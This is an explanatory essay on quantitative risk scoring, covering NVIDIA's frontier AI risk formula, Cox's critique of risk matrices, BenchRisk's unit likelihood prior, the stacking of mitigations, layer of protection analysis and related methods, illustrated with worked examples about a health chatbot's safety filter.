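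Krisper objects that the severity scale ranks four kinds of effect as if they differed only in degree: annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of primary functions, and safety failures. Krisper also asks why a hazard should count as smaller just because people can detect it. Detection does reduce risk if somebody can act on it in time. The product of occurrence, detection and severity is an expected loss if occurrence is the probability that a fault arises, detection is the probability that the checks miss it, and severity is the average loss from a missed fault. For the chatbot with a filter that catches nine in ten dangerous replies whatever their consequences, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $11,980, or about $1.20 per request. The detection term here is the filter's miss rate, so an assessor who gives the filter a good detection rating and then also applies a reduction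 factor for it has counted it twice. If a company discovers dangerous replies only after patients have acted on them, detection should get no credit for preventing those patients' injuries.

Hospitals still use risk priority numbers. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare three ways of checking a cancer patient's proton-therapy plan. Experts scored 44 failure modes, first with no check and then with each of the three. The total risk score fell by 40.3 percent when the check used the treatment machine's log files, by 34.7 percent when instruments measured the radiation dose, and by 8.5 percent when separate software recalculated the dose.

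Emert and colleagues call their method semi-quantitative and warn readers not to treat the ranking as a calibrated estimate of clinical risk, so a 40.3 percent lower score doesn't mean 40.3 percent fewer injured patients. The large gap between recalculation and the other checks probably reflects a real difference in how many failure modes each can catch, but differently spaced ratings might reverse the small gap between 40.3 and 34.7 percent. Emert and colleagues recommend combining the checks rather than choosing one, and using each where it catches the most. This recommendation depends less on the exact totals.

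### NVIDIA's formula

The chipmaker NVIDIA uses a formula of this family for AI models. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set it out in a policy that applies from August 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the document as NVIDIA's safety policy that December. An assessor scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

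Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). The other four ratings can each be 0.5, 1 or 2.

| Rating | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Speed of onset | Gradual | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easily detected | Hard to detect | Latent fault |
| Predictability | Localized | Uniform | Random |

The severity score combines only duration and speed of onset, so the formula has no term for how much harm a hazard does or how many people it harms. A chatbot that instantly and permanently deletes one customer's holiday photos gets the maximum severity of 4, the same as one whose advice immediately kills someone. The frequency scale is too narrow, because a high-probability hazard can score at most four times as much as an otherwise identical hazard of very low probability, even if it happens ten thousand times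 as often.

Mixing sums with products also makes the value of a mitigation depend on ratings that the mitigation doesn't change. Slowing a hazard's onset from instantaneous to gradual lowers severity from 4 to 2.5 (37.5 percent) if the hazard is permanent, but from 2.5 to 1 (60 percent) if it is transient. Simkin and colleagues give no reason why slowing the onset should help more when the hazard is transient.

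Their template for recording an assessment has an example, a model that could spread disinformation. It starts with a risk of 49 and has a residual risk of 5 after three controls: blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting the rate of requests slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect. The formula can't produce 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and this is one way to get from there to 5:

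| | Frequency | Duration | Speed of onset | Detectability | Predictability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 48 |
| After the controls | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The only other route also requires the frequency to fall from 4 to 1, so the prompt filter would have to make a high-probability hazard very improbable. Simkin and colleagues offer the figures only as a template, so the impossible starting score does no direct harm, but it suggests that whoever filled in the template chose the numbers without using the formula.

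Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of 12 AI companies for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They praised NVIDIA for breaking severity into parts and for adding observability, the formula's term for detectability and predictability combined. They also found it unclear how NVIDIA's staff arrive at the individual ratings, and judged the method too high-level to count as risk modeling because it doesn't trace the steps by which a model could cause harm. NVIDIA doesn't explain why the risk in the example drops from 49 to exactly 5, or why 5 is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues would prefer a limit in real units, such as a given chance of a given number of deaths. They gave none of the 12 companies any credit for defining this kind of limit as a probability times a severity.

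Simkin and colleagues write that the exact quantity of each risk provides little insight, because people perceive risks differently, and that comparing relative levels across models and types of risk is far more valuable. However, the score has no term for the size of the harm, which makes comparisons least reliable when the risks are unlike. The score is better suited to comparing similar hazards, where the amount of harm is roughly the same.

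### Cox's case against risk matrices

A risk matrix needs no multiplication, but its users expect a hazard in a higher-level cell to have a larger expected loss than one in a lower-level cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found in a mathematical analysis that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent.

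A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel describe an oil-industry matrix whose top severity category starts at $20 million. A loss of $20 million gets the same severity rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout of 2010 cost BP.

Another cause is the shape of the cells. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that goes through Cox's proofs, plots impact along the bottom of the matrix and probability up the side. Points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a larger impact has to go with a smaller probability. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve always cuts across them. Suppose a green (lowest-risk) cell and a red (highest-risk) cell meet at an impact of 0.5, and both cover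 probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. A hazard near the top of the green cell, with impact 0.49 and probability 0.59, has an expected loss of 0.29. A hazard near the bottom of the red cell, with impact 0.51 and probability 0.41, has an expected loss of only 0.21.

A matrix that reliably separates the highest risk level from the lowest therefore needs at least one level between them, and no cell at the highest level can touch one at the lowest. The Department of Defense's 2012 matrix meets this condition, since none of its "high" cells touches a "low" one. Errors between neighboring levels are still possible in any matrix.

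Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards are rarer. Cox's example is a two-by-two matrix that rates a hazard as low risk if its frequency and severity are both low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose that every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity, and that "high" means 0.5 or more.

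| Frequency | Severity | Level in the matrix | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard on this line that the matrix rates low has a larger expected loss than every hazard it rates medium. Using the matrix to decide which of a low and a medium hazard is worse would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is less accurate than tossing a coin and being right half the time.

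The straight line is artificial, but negative correlation between likelihood and severity is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect it in many, if not most, places where people use matrices, because organizations have already worked hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. This is a problem for scoring residual risk, because mitigation tends to create the conditions in which a matrix performs worst.

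Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an older version of the military matrix. One ounce of fuel leaks five times an hour from one source, and ten pounds leak once a week from another. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category. The matrix rates the small leak a medium risk because its severity is negligible, and the large one a high risk because its severity is marginal or critical. Yet the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the large one. The example assumes that damage is proportional to the amount of fuel. If an ounce evaporates harmlessly but ten pounds at once would reach a river, the matrix ranks the two leaks correctly.

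### A test on real data, and the defense

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections and contaminants that patients can get from donated blood. They took frequencies from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996 and assigned each one a severity from 10 to 100,000 by their own judgment. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, strongly negative, as Cox's argument requires.

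On the real data, the matrix put the levels in the right order. The Epstein-Barr virus, a medium risk, had a frequency times severity of 90, while no low risk exceeded 3. Range compression was substantial, since the low risks ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But the data contained no high risks and few medium ones, so an ordering error had few chances to appear. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore generated four more points from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were medium risks with values of 0.21 and 0.50, well below the 3 of the TT virus, which the matrix rated low. The study confirms that the error can occur with realistic numbers, but not how often it occurs, because the added points do not represent actual infections.

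Its severity scale is also open to question. The TT virus was present in 30 percent of donors and had a severity of 10, giving a risk of 3. HIV was present in one in a million donors and had a severity of 100,000, giving a risk of 0.1. By this calculation, the TT virus was 30 times as great a risk as HIV, even though its severity category covers minimal injuries that need little or no treatment. A severity of 0.1 for the TT virus would have reversed the order. The frequencies came from data, but the products also depend on judgments about how many mild infections equal one fatal one.

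Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should not abandon matrices entirely, but should use them to inform decisions rather than drive them. They consider matrices useful for prompting discussion about which risks are high and which are low. Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but defends them as a way to keep workshops on track, treat risks consistently and summarize them in one picture. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found that some matrices for issuing weather warnings can lower the warning level as a hazard becomes more likely, and they designed a framework to make such warnings coherent.

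Risk matrices could plausibly improve decisions, but there is little evidence that they do. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could not find any published scientific study showing it. People who disagree about whether a hazard is "occasional" or "remote" have to explain their reasons to each other, and this may well be the most useful part of the exercise. But a group could have the same discussion without a grid or multiplied ratings, by estimating a rough probability and loss for each scenario in a list. It could then legitimately multiply those numbers.

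## Starting every failure at a likelihood of one

BenchRisk starts every failure mode at a likelihood of 1.0, as if each were certain to occur until someone mitigates it. McGregor and colleagues justify this prior only as a worst-case viewpoint.

In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Software Contained in Medical Devices* (2005), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated risk in general as the severity of an injury times its probability, but made an exception for software because traditional statistics can't give the probability of failures caused by design flaws. It advised companies to assume that the failure will occur and to judge the risk by the severity of the injury. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* adds that software doesn't wear out. A program with a mistake in its dose calculation fails whenever a nurse enters numbers that trigger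 it.

Starting every failure at a likelihood of one requires no data, which is useful because it is hard to see how anyone could count the developers who quietly tune their models to a benchmark. It also stops an assessor who wants a product to look safe from dismissing an awkward failure mode by rating it at 0.01. In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced the 2005 guidance, the FDA warns that unrealistically low estimates can lead companies to choose the wrong safeguards. It suggests setting the probability of a software failure to 1 when a company can't estimate it.

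Starting every failure at a likelihood of one still requires some judgment about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which failure modes to list. A far-fetched failure mode counts as certain if it is listed and impossible if it is left off. The FDA, for example, tells companies to leave out "purely hypothetical" risks when they work out how much documentation a device needs.

### What it does to the arithmetic

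If every likelihood is set to 1, the risk before mitigation equals the severity, so frequent and rare failures of equal severity rank the same. For example, if two failure modes both have a severity of 0.8 and a mitigation halves each likelihood, both get a residual score of 0.4. If their true likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.02, the residual scores should be 0.36 and 0.008.

| Failure mode | Likelihood used | Starting risk | Residual risk | Risk removed |
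|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1.0 (unit prior) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Frequent | 0.9 (true) | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rare | 1.0 (unit prior) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rare | 0.02 (true) | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The unit prior credits both mitigations with removing 0.4. That is slightly too much for the frequent failure and 50 times too much for the rare one. If p is the true likelihood, s the severity and a the reduction factor, then

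risk removed, with a unit prior = s × a

risk removed, in fact = p × s × a

The unit prior therefore overstates both the risk removed and the residual risk by a factor of 1/p. Overstating the residual risk is cautious when someone is deciding whether a product is safe enough to release, because the true residual risk can't be higher than the score as long as the severity and the reduction factor are right.

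The same error misleads a team choosing which failure to work on. Suppose the team can either halve the frequent failure or prevent 90 percent of the rare one, but not both. Under the unit prior, the first option appears to remove 0.40 points of risk and the second 0.72, so the team works on the rare failure. This removes a true risk of 0.0144, while halving the frequent failure would have removed 0.36, or 25 times as much.

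BenchRisk's published scores are percentages, so an overstatement that is the same for every failure mode cancels out. If every true likelihood were 0.1, the risk removed and the total risk would both shrink tenfold. The distortion comes from differences between likelihoods. If a dimension contained only the two failure modes in the table, a benchmark would score 25 whether it halved the risk from the rare one or the frequent one. Halving the rare one would actually remove about 1 percent of the total risk, while halving the frequent one would remove about 49 percent.

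Whether a likelihood of 1 is the worst case depends on the unit. A probability can't exceed 1, but the number of failures in a year can. Without its filter, the health chatbot gives about 1,000 dangerous replies to the million requests it gets in a year. An assessor who enters a likelihood of 1 per year and multiplies it by the loss from one dangerous reply leaves out the other 999. A likelihood of 1 per request would mean a million dangerous replies a year. BenchRisk doesn't tie likelihood to a unit, so its users can't tell which of these a 1.0 is closer to.

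The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100 percent probability of software failure. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, objects that this makes the risk of stand-alone software look unacceptable in nearly every case. Since 2015, the standard has required the assumption only for sorting software into safety classes. It suits that purpose because the classes depend on how much harm the software could do if it failed. BenchRisk, by contrast, uses the assumption to measure how much risk a mitigation removes, and that reduction depends on how often the failure would have happened without the mitigation.

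### Reading the likelihood as conditional

A starting likelihood of 1 makes more sense if it is conditional on a demand (an occasion when the safeguard has to work) or on an attempt to cause the failure. Analysts who protect nuclear sites and other critical facilities use such a figure. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, give the full equation used at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory:

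R = PA × (1 − PE) × C

*Integrated PE Tool (IPET)* (Roehrig, Snell and Bhardwaj, 2007) defines a "conditional risk" alongside the full risk. Conditional risk is 1 − PE, where PE is the probability that the security system stops an attack. If a site's fences and guards stop 90 percent of attacks, its conditional risk is 0.1, whether attackers come every week or never. This figure describes only the defenses, so an analyst who wants the full risk has to multiply it by PA, the likelihood of an attack, and C, the consequence if the attack succeeds.

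BenchRisk's failure mode 46, unlimited runs of a benchmark, could work the same way. The likelihood would then be the chance that a developer who tries to tune a model to the benchmark succeeds. Restricting the runs leaves a residual risk of 0.24, which would apply to each developer who tries. Averaged over all developers, the risk would be 0.012 if 5 percent try and 0.192 if 80 percent try.

This reading fits BenchRisk only partly. McGregor and colleagues define likelihood to include the chance that anybody tries. A conditional likelihood of 1 also means that every attempt succeeds if nothing prevents it, but some developers with unlimited runs will gain little. When the failure is an accident, such as a user misreading a chart of scores, the demand is a user looking at the chart, and many users will read it correctly without help.

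Other failure modes depend on facts that an assessor can look up. For example, AILuminate used language models to write questions and BBQ did not, so the assessor doesn't have to guess how likely that was. BenchRisk lists "the creators wrote every question themselves" as a mitigation, which returns some information about likelihood to the score.

In medical software, more steps separate a failure from harm. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* rejects the common belief that the 100 percent applies to harm. In an example from the Johner Institute, a program displays the wrong medicine, but someone may notice, and a patient who takes it may tolerate it. Suppose staff miss one error in ten, and one in 20 patients who take the wrong medicine suffers serious harm. The probability that an error causes serious harm is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.05,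 or 1 in 200. If the program makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 prescriptions, the probability of serious harm is 1 in 2 million per prescription.

### Why some analysts leave the attack rate out

In *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, a Sandia presentation, Wyss (2022) makes a good case against estimating the probability of an attack. The analyst would have to predict that some group will exist, want this outcome, find a weakness, obtain the tools, accept the danger and prefer this target to all others. The probability also depends on the defenses. A pipe bursts just as often whether or not the emergency cooling works, but an attacker who sees a stronger fence may give up or go to another site. An equation with a fixed attack probability leaves out both responses. Wyss quotes Cox, a critic of risk matrices, who thinks the likelihood of an attack should be a result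 of the analysis, not an input.

Past attack rates have the same weakness. Some people proposed using a low attack frequency in risk calculations for US Department of Energy sites, partly to save money. *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process* argues that attacks are rare because the sites are well protected, not because nobody wants to attack them. If so, using the low frequency to justify fewer guards would make attacks more likely. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* similarly recommends judging water systems by their security, because past attacks reveal little about how a facility would withstand an unexpected one.

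Wyss proposes ranking attacks by their consequences and their difficulty, judged by factors such as the number of people, the skills and the equipment they require. Difficulty changes more slowly than likelihood, and defenders can increase it. An attack that one amateur could carry out is more urgent than an equally harmful one that needs a trained team and an insider, and this ranking keeps that distinction, which is lost when every likelihood starts at one. An assessor could similarly record whether getting past a chatbot's filter takes one reworded question or a week of work.

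Wyss is concerned with long-term planning against rare, extreme attacks, and accepts that attack probabilities are useful in the short term, when they draw on current intelligence. Wyss's argument is weak for accidental failures. The health chatbot recommends dangerous doses without anyone trying to make it do so, and this happens often enough that the cases can be counted.

### Starting from the initiating event

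Safety engineers usually start from the frequency of an initiating event, the first thing to go wrong in a chain that could end in harm. Wyss gives their equation as the frequency of the initiating event, times the probability that it leads to the consequence, times the size of the consequence. Layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, starts the same way.

For the chatbot, the initiating event is the model drafting a dangerous reply. The table uses the filter that misses one in ten of these replies, whatever their consequences, and the average loss of $11,980 per dangerous reply.

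| | Starting from the measured frequency | Starting from a likelihood of 1 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drafts per year | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous replies that reach users | 100 | 100,000 |
| Expected loss with the filter | $1.2 million | $1.2 billion |
| Loss prevented by the filter | $10.8 million | $10.8 billion |

At $50 million a year, the filter costs more than the harm it prevents if we use the measured frequency, but it appears to cost much less than that harm if we assume a likelihood of one.

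### Where a base rate for AI could come from

A base rate is how often a failure happens before an assessor accounts for any mitigation. Public records of AI incidents are one possible source, but they count failures without counting the uses that went well. Forty reports of dangerous medical advice would be alarming out of 10,000 requests but reassuring out of 10 billion. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore requires a unit and a denominator for every rate. Incident records also miss any harm that nobody traced to an AI system.

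A company can get the denominator from its own usage data. It can then draw a random sample of replies and pay doctors to check them. A new product has no usage data, so the Johner Institute suggests using figures from a comparable earlier product. This works less well if the new product runs on a different AI model, which may fail in different ways.

Usage data also usually comes from a system whose safeguards are already on. If the chatbot's logs show 1 dangerous reply in 10,000 with the filter running, an assessor might enter that as the starting likelihood and then apply the filter's reduction factor of 0.9. The result would be 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low because the calculation counts the filter twice. Srivastava adds that the rate of deliberate misuse attempts changes in response to the system and its controls, so last year's rate may not hold after the company changes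 the filter.

Before release, a company can test the model with the filter off, but tests for rare failures have to be very large. By Srivastava's figures, it takes 2,995 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, showing that fatal advice occurs in fewer than one in a million requests would take about 3 million such trials. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use.

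Without data, experts can estimate a range. The Johner Institute considers it reasonable to assume that well-developed and thoroughly tested new software fails in at most 1 in 100 uses, but doesn't derive the figure from data. Wyss warns that a single best guess can mislead decision-makers, while a range that reflects all the uncertainty may be too wide to support any decision.

Even a wide range of likelihood estimates can be enough to decide which failure to fix first when failure modes differ greatly. Suppose experts put the likelihood of the rare failure, whose severity is 0.8, between 0.002 and 0.2. Halving that likelihood would remove between 0.0008 and 0.08 of risk. Halving the likelihood of the frequent failure would remove 0.36, more than four times the top of that range, so the team should fix the frequent failure first. If the experts' range instead went up to 0.95, halving the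 rare failure's likelihood could remove as much as 0.38, and the team wouldn't know which to fix first. With the unit prior, each mitigation appears to remove 0.4 in either case.

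## How several mitigations are combined

Most systems have more than one safeguard against the same failure. BenchRisk, for example, lists eight possible mitigations for benchmark questions written with a language model. A scoring scheme needs a rule for combining them, and the usual one is stacking, which multiplies together the fractions of risk that the mitigations leave:

residual risk = starting likelihood × severity × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

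where r₁ to rₙ are the reduction factors of the n mitigations. A factor can apply to the likelihood or to the severity, and the product is the same either way.

Suppose a failure mode has a severity of 0.8 and, as in BenchRisk, a starting likelihood of 1. If two mitigations each halve the likelihood and a third lowers the severity by a quarter, the likelihood falls to 0.25 and the severity to 0.6. The residual risk is then 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

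The order of the mitigations doesn't affect this total, because they are multiplied. Each mitigation removes a share of what the others have left, so returns diminish. If a team kept adding mitigations that halve the likelihood, the first would remove 0.4, the second 0.2 and the tenth less than 0.001. The risk reaches zero only if one of the factors is exactly 1, and then the other mitigations make no difference.

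Many weak mitigations can appear as effective as one strong one. Ten mitigations that each remove 20 percent of the risk leave about 11 percent, while a single mitigation that removes 90 percent leaves 10 percent. The 11 percent figure is correct only if each of the ten removes 20 percent of the risk the others leave, which requires them to be independent.

Rating errors matter most for the strongest mitigations, because the residual risk depends on 1 − r. Rating a mitigation at 0.55 when the correct value is 0.5 makes the residual risk 10 percent too low, while rating one at 0.95 when the correct value is 0.9 makes it 50 percent too low.

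### What one mitigation is worth

The credit for each mitigation depends on the order, although the total doesn't. This table shows how much risk each step removes in the example above.

| Order | First step | Second step | Third step | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, likelihood, severity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Severity, likelihood, likelihood | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

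The severity reduction removes 0.05 if it comes last and 0.20 if it comes first. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. A team that has no mitigations yet and can afford only one should compare what each would remove alone, which is 0.40 for either halving and 0.20 for the severity reduction. A team that has all three and wants to save money by dropping the severity reduction should use 0.05, because the risk would rise by that amount.

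Together, the three mitigations lower the risk by 0.65, but neither set of figures adds up to that total. The amounts that each would remove alone add up to 1.0, which is more than the starting risk of 0.8. The amounts by which the risk would rise if the team dropped each one (0.15, 0.15 and 0.05) add up to only 0.35. To divide the whole 0.65, the team can average each mitigation's credit over all six possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. Each halving then gets about 0.267 and the severity reduction about 0.117. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't show which mitigation to buy or drop.

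BenchRisk awards points once per failure mode, so its published scores don't depend on the order of the mitigations. However, in their examples, McGregor and colleagues give each mitigation points as if it acted alone. Restricting evaluation on demand earns 0.56 points against unlimited runs of a benchmark. If the benchmark's operators had already halved the likelihood of that failure in some other way, the restriction would add only 0.28.

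### When a mitigation changes which cases remain

Stacking mitigations gives the wrong score when one of them changes the average severity, as the health chatbot's filter did when it missed the fatal replies. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 mild harmful replies a month, with a loss of 1 each, and 10 severe ones, with a loss of 100 each. A filter stops all the mild replies but none of the severe ones.

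| | Without the filter | With the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 10 | 90 percent lower |
| Average loss per harmful reply | 10.9 | 100 | About 9 times higher |
| Total loss | 1,090 | 1,000 | About 8 percent lower |

Measured by the number of replies it removes, the filter has a reduction factor of 0.9, so stacking gives a remaining loss of 109 when the correct figure is 1,000. The remaining replies are on average about 9.2 times as harmful as replies were before filtering, so stacking would give the correct figure only with a severity factor of about −8.2.

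Suppose the company can add a second filter that stops half of the severe replies and none of the mild ones. Alone, it would stop only 5 of the 100 replies, a reduction factor of 0.05 by count, but it would prevent a loss of 500, more than five times as much as the first filter does. With both filters running, the actual loss is 500, while combining the two reduction factors gives an estimate of about 104.

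Measuring each filter by the share of the loss it prevents (8 and 46 percent) works much better and gives about 541. The assessor can get exactly 500 by treating mild and severe replies as separate failure modes and giving each filter a separate factor for each mode. Two filters then need four factors instead of two, but the extra work is worth doing when a mitigation works much better on some cases than on others.

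### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use the same multiplication in layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, or AIChE, explains that companies developed it in the 1990s as a simplified method that relies on conservative rules and estimates to the nearest power of ten. The analyst chooses one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event happens, and multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each protective layer:

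accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

A layer's PFD is the probability that it fails when needed, which is 1 minus the reduction factor. A layer that stops nine accidents in ten has a PFD of 0.1. Engineers also use the inverse of the PFD, here 10, and confusingly call it the "risk reduction factor".

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the 2005 Buncefield fuel depot explosion, shows how to estimate the first term when the initiating event is a human error. If a worker does a task once a week and has a 0.01 chance of making a particular mistake each time, the mistake happens 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 times a year. Suppose the mistake is to open the wrong valve and send fuel to a tank that is nearly full. The tank has an alarm with a PFD of 0.1 and an automatic shut-off with a PFD of 0.01. The tank will then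 overflow 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 times a year, or about once in 1,900 years. If the company will tolerate only one overflow in 10,000 years, it needs another layer with a PFD of at most about 0.19.

Not every overflow kills someone, so if the company's limit is a frequency of deaths instead of overflows, the analyst can also multiply by "conditional modifiers", such as the probabilities that the fuel ignites, that someone is nearby and that this person dies. AIChE notes that assuming ignition is certain is the easiest approach but can significantly overstate the risk. Starting every failure at a likelihood of one is also easy and can also overstate the risk.

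The biggest difference between LOPA and BenchRisk is that LOPA gives a safeguard credit only if it qualifies. The safeguard must be able to stop the accident regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. AIChE also lists functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and the management of changes as core attributes. A shorter list in teaching slides from Purdue University requires the layer to be designed for the specific hazard, to be independent and auditable, and to reduce the risk at least tenfold.

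Under the tenfold rule, a mitigation with a reduction factor of 0.7 gets no credit. Ten mitigations that each remove 20 percent of the risk would leave 11 percent of it if their factors were multiplied, but 100 percent under the tenfold rule. The rule leaves out some real protection, but it stops an analyst from reaching an acceptable score by combining many small, poorly supported reductions.

The consultancy Primatech warns that mistakes in qualifying safeguards are common, and that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. Under the British guidance, for example, an alarm counts in a simple LOPA only if its sensor, signal, operator and means of stopping the flow are all separate from the other layers and from whatever started the accident. If a faulty level gauge caused the overfilling and also controls the alarm, the alarm gets no credit. In the example of the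 wrong valve, the alarm has to alert someone other than the worker who opened the valve.

The operator also needs enough time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act. One of the guidance's example tanks fills at up to 1,200 cubic meters an hour, so an alarm set 20 centimeters below the automatic shut-off level gives the operator five minutes. Unless the company has the whole alarm function formally assessed, the analyst can't claim a PFD below 0.1 for it, however reliable the sensor is. People may take less care if they know a second person will catch their mistakes, so the guidance is equally strict about crediting such checks and allows no credit if the analyst is in doubt.

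### Safeguards that only lower severity

LOPA works best for layers that either prevent an accident or fail to. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) examines safeguards that only reduce the severity of an accident that has already begun, such as smoke extraction during a fire. These safeguards can partly succeed, lead to several possible outcomes, and often share equipment, so LOPA's method of multiplying failure probabilities doesn't suit them.

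Jahanian's example is a six-kilometer road tunnel with 0.7 fires a year. The figures are realistic, but Jahanian altered them to protect confidentiality. The tunnel has five safety functions, which are automatic and manual firefighting, automatic and manual smoke extraction, and evacuation. These depend on ten subsystems, such as heat detectors, fans and the human operator. Each subsystem either works or doesn't, so the tunnel has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. For each state, Jahanian multiplies the probabilities that each subsystem is working or has failed, works out which functions would succeed, and assigns a consequence. To get the yearly frequency of each consequence, Jahanian adds the probabilities of the states that lead to it and multiplies the total by 0.7.

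Jahanian used trial and error to find how reliable the automatic smoke extraction had to be. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 was too high, but 0.004 was low enough.

| Consequence | Tolerable frequency per year | With a PFD of 0.1 | With a PFD of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (deaths) | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.00098 |
| Major (permanent disabilities) | 0.01 | 0.0103 | 0.0083 |
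| Moderate (hospital care or over $5 million in damage) | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Minor | 1 | 0.636 | 0.671 |

The tunnel has 0.7 fires a year with or without better smoke extraction. Better extraction only moves some of them to milder categories, so minor fires become more frequent.

In Jahanian's model, a fire is catastrophic only if the evacuation and both kinds of smoke extraction fail. Smoke extraction can save lives if the evacuation fails, but it doesn't change the consequence if the evacuation succeeds. A single severity factor couldn't represent this, because stacking would apply the same percentage reduction in both situations. Stacking would also treat the three functions as independent, although they share a control system. With a PFD of 0.1, multiplying their separate failure probabilities gives about 0.003 catastrophic fires a year, roughly an eighth of the correct figure.

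The method still requires a strict cutoff between success and failure. Jahanian suggests counting a ventilation damper with several slats as open if at least 60 percent of them open. A damper with 59 percent of its slats open then counts as a complete failure. The analyst also has to decide in advance which combinations of failures lead to which consequence, and a mistake in that decision would affect hundreds of states at once.

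### Dividing, finding the weakest link, and adding

Some recent schemes for AI don't use a reduction factor for each mitigation. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose FRIESA-K, a formula for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It multiplies five terms for the frequency of a threat, how easily it can reach and exploit the system, and how severe and widespread the harm would be. It then divides the product by K, the strength of the controls:

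K = probability of catastrophe without the controls ÷ probability of catastrophe with them

Dividing by K is the same as multiplying by 1/K, so this method differs from stacking mainly in notation. In an example with a warehouse robot, K is 1.527, which leaves about 65 percent of the risk and corresponds to a reduction factor of 0.35. If two controls act on separate steps of a failure and each has a K of 2, their combined K is about 4, which leaves about a quarter of the risk. Karim and colleagues don't assume this always holds, and say analysts must model overlapping controls together.

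The more useful difference is that the analyst gets K from a model instead of rating the controls. In the model, the system moves at certain rates between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. The analyst uses it to calculate the probability of catastrophe within a chosen time, with and without the controls. Building the model makes the analyst spell out what the controls do, but the probabilities are only as reliable as the rates. Karim and colleagues present their examples as demonstrations and have not calibrated the resulting scores, such as 2,563,283 for the robot, to money or physical harm.

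K also depends on the time period chosen. Suppose a compromised system has a constant chance of catastrophe, at a rate of one per hour, and a control halves that rate. K is almost 2 over one minute, about 1.6 over an hour, and about 1.01 over ten hours, because by then the catastrophe is almost certain with or without the control. A control that only delays a catastrophe looks valuable over a short period and worthless over a long one, unless someone uses the extra time to intervene.

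*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule designed mainly for threats from attackers. It breaks an attack into objectives that must all succeed and lists the routes to each. An objective is as likely as its easiest route, and the whole attack is as likely as its hardest objective. The analyst then combines this likelihood with the impact in a matrix that gives a risk from 1 to 9.

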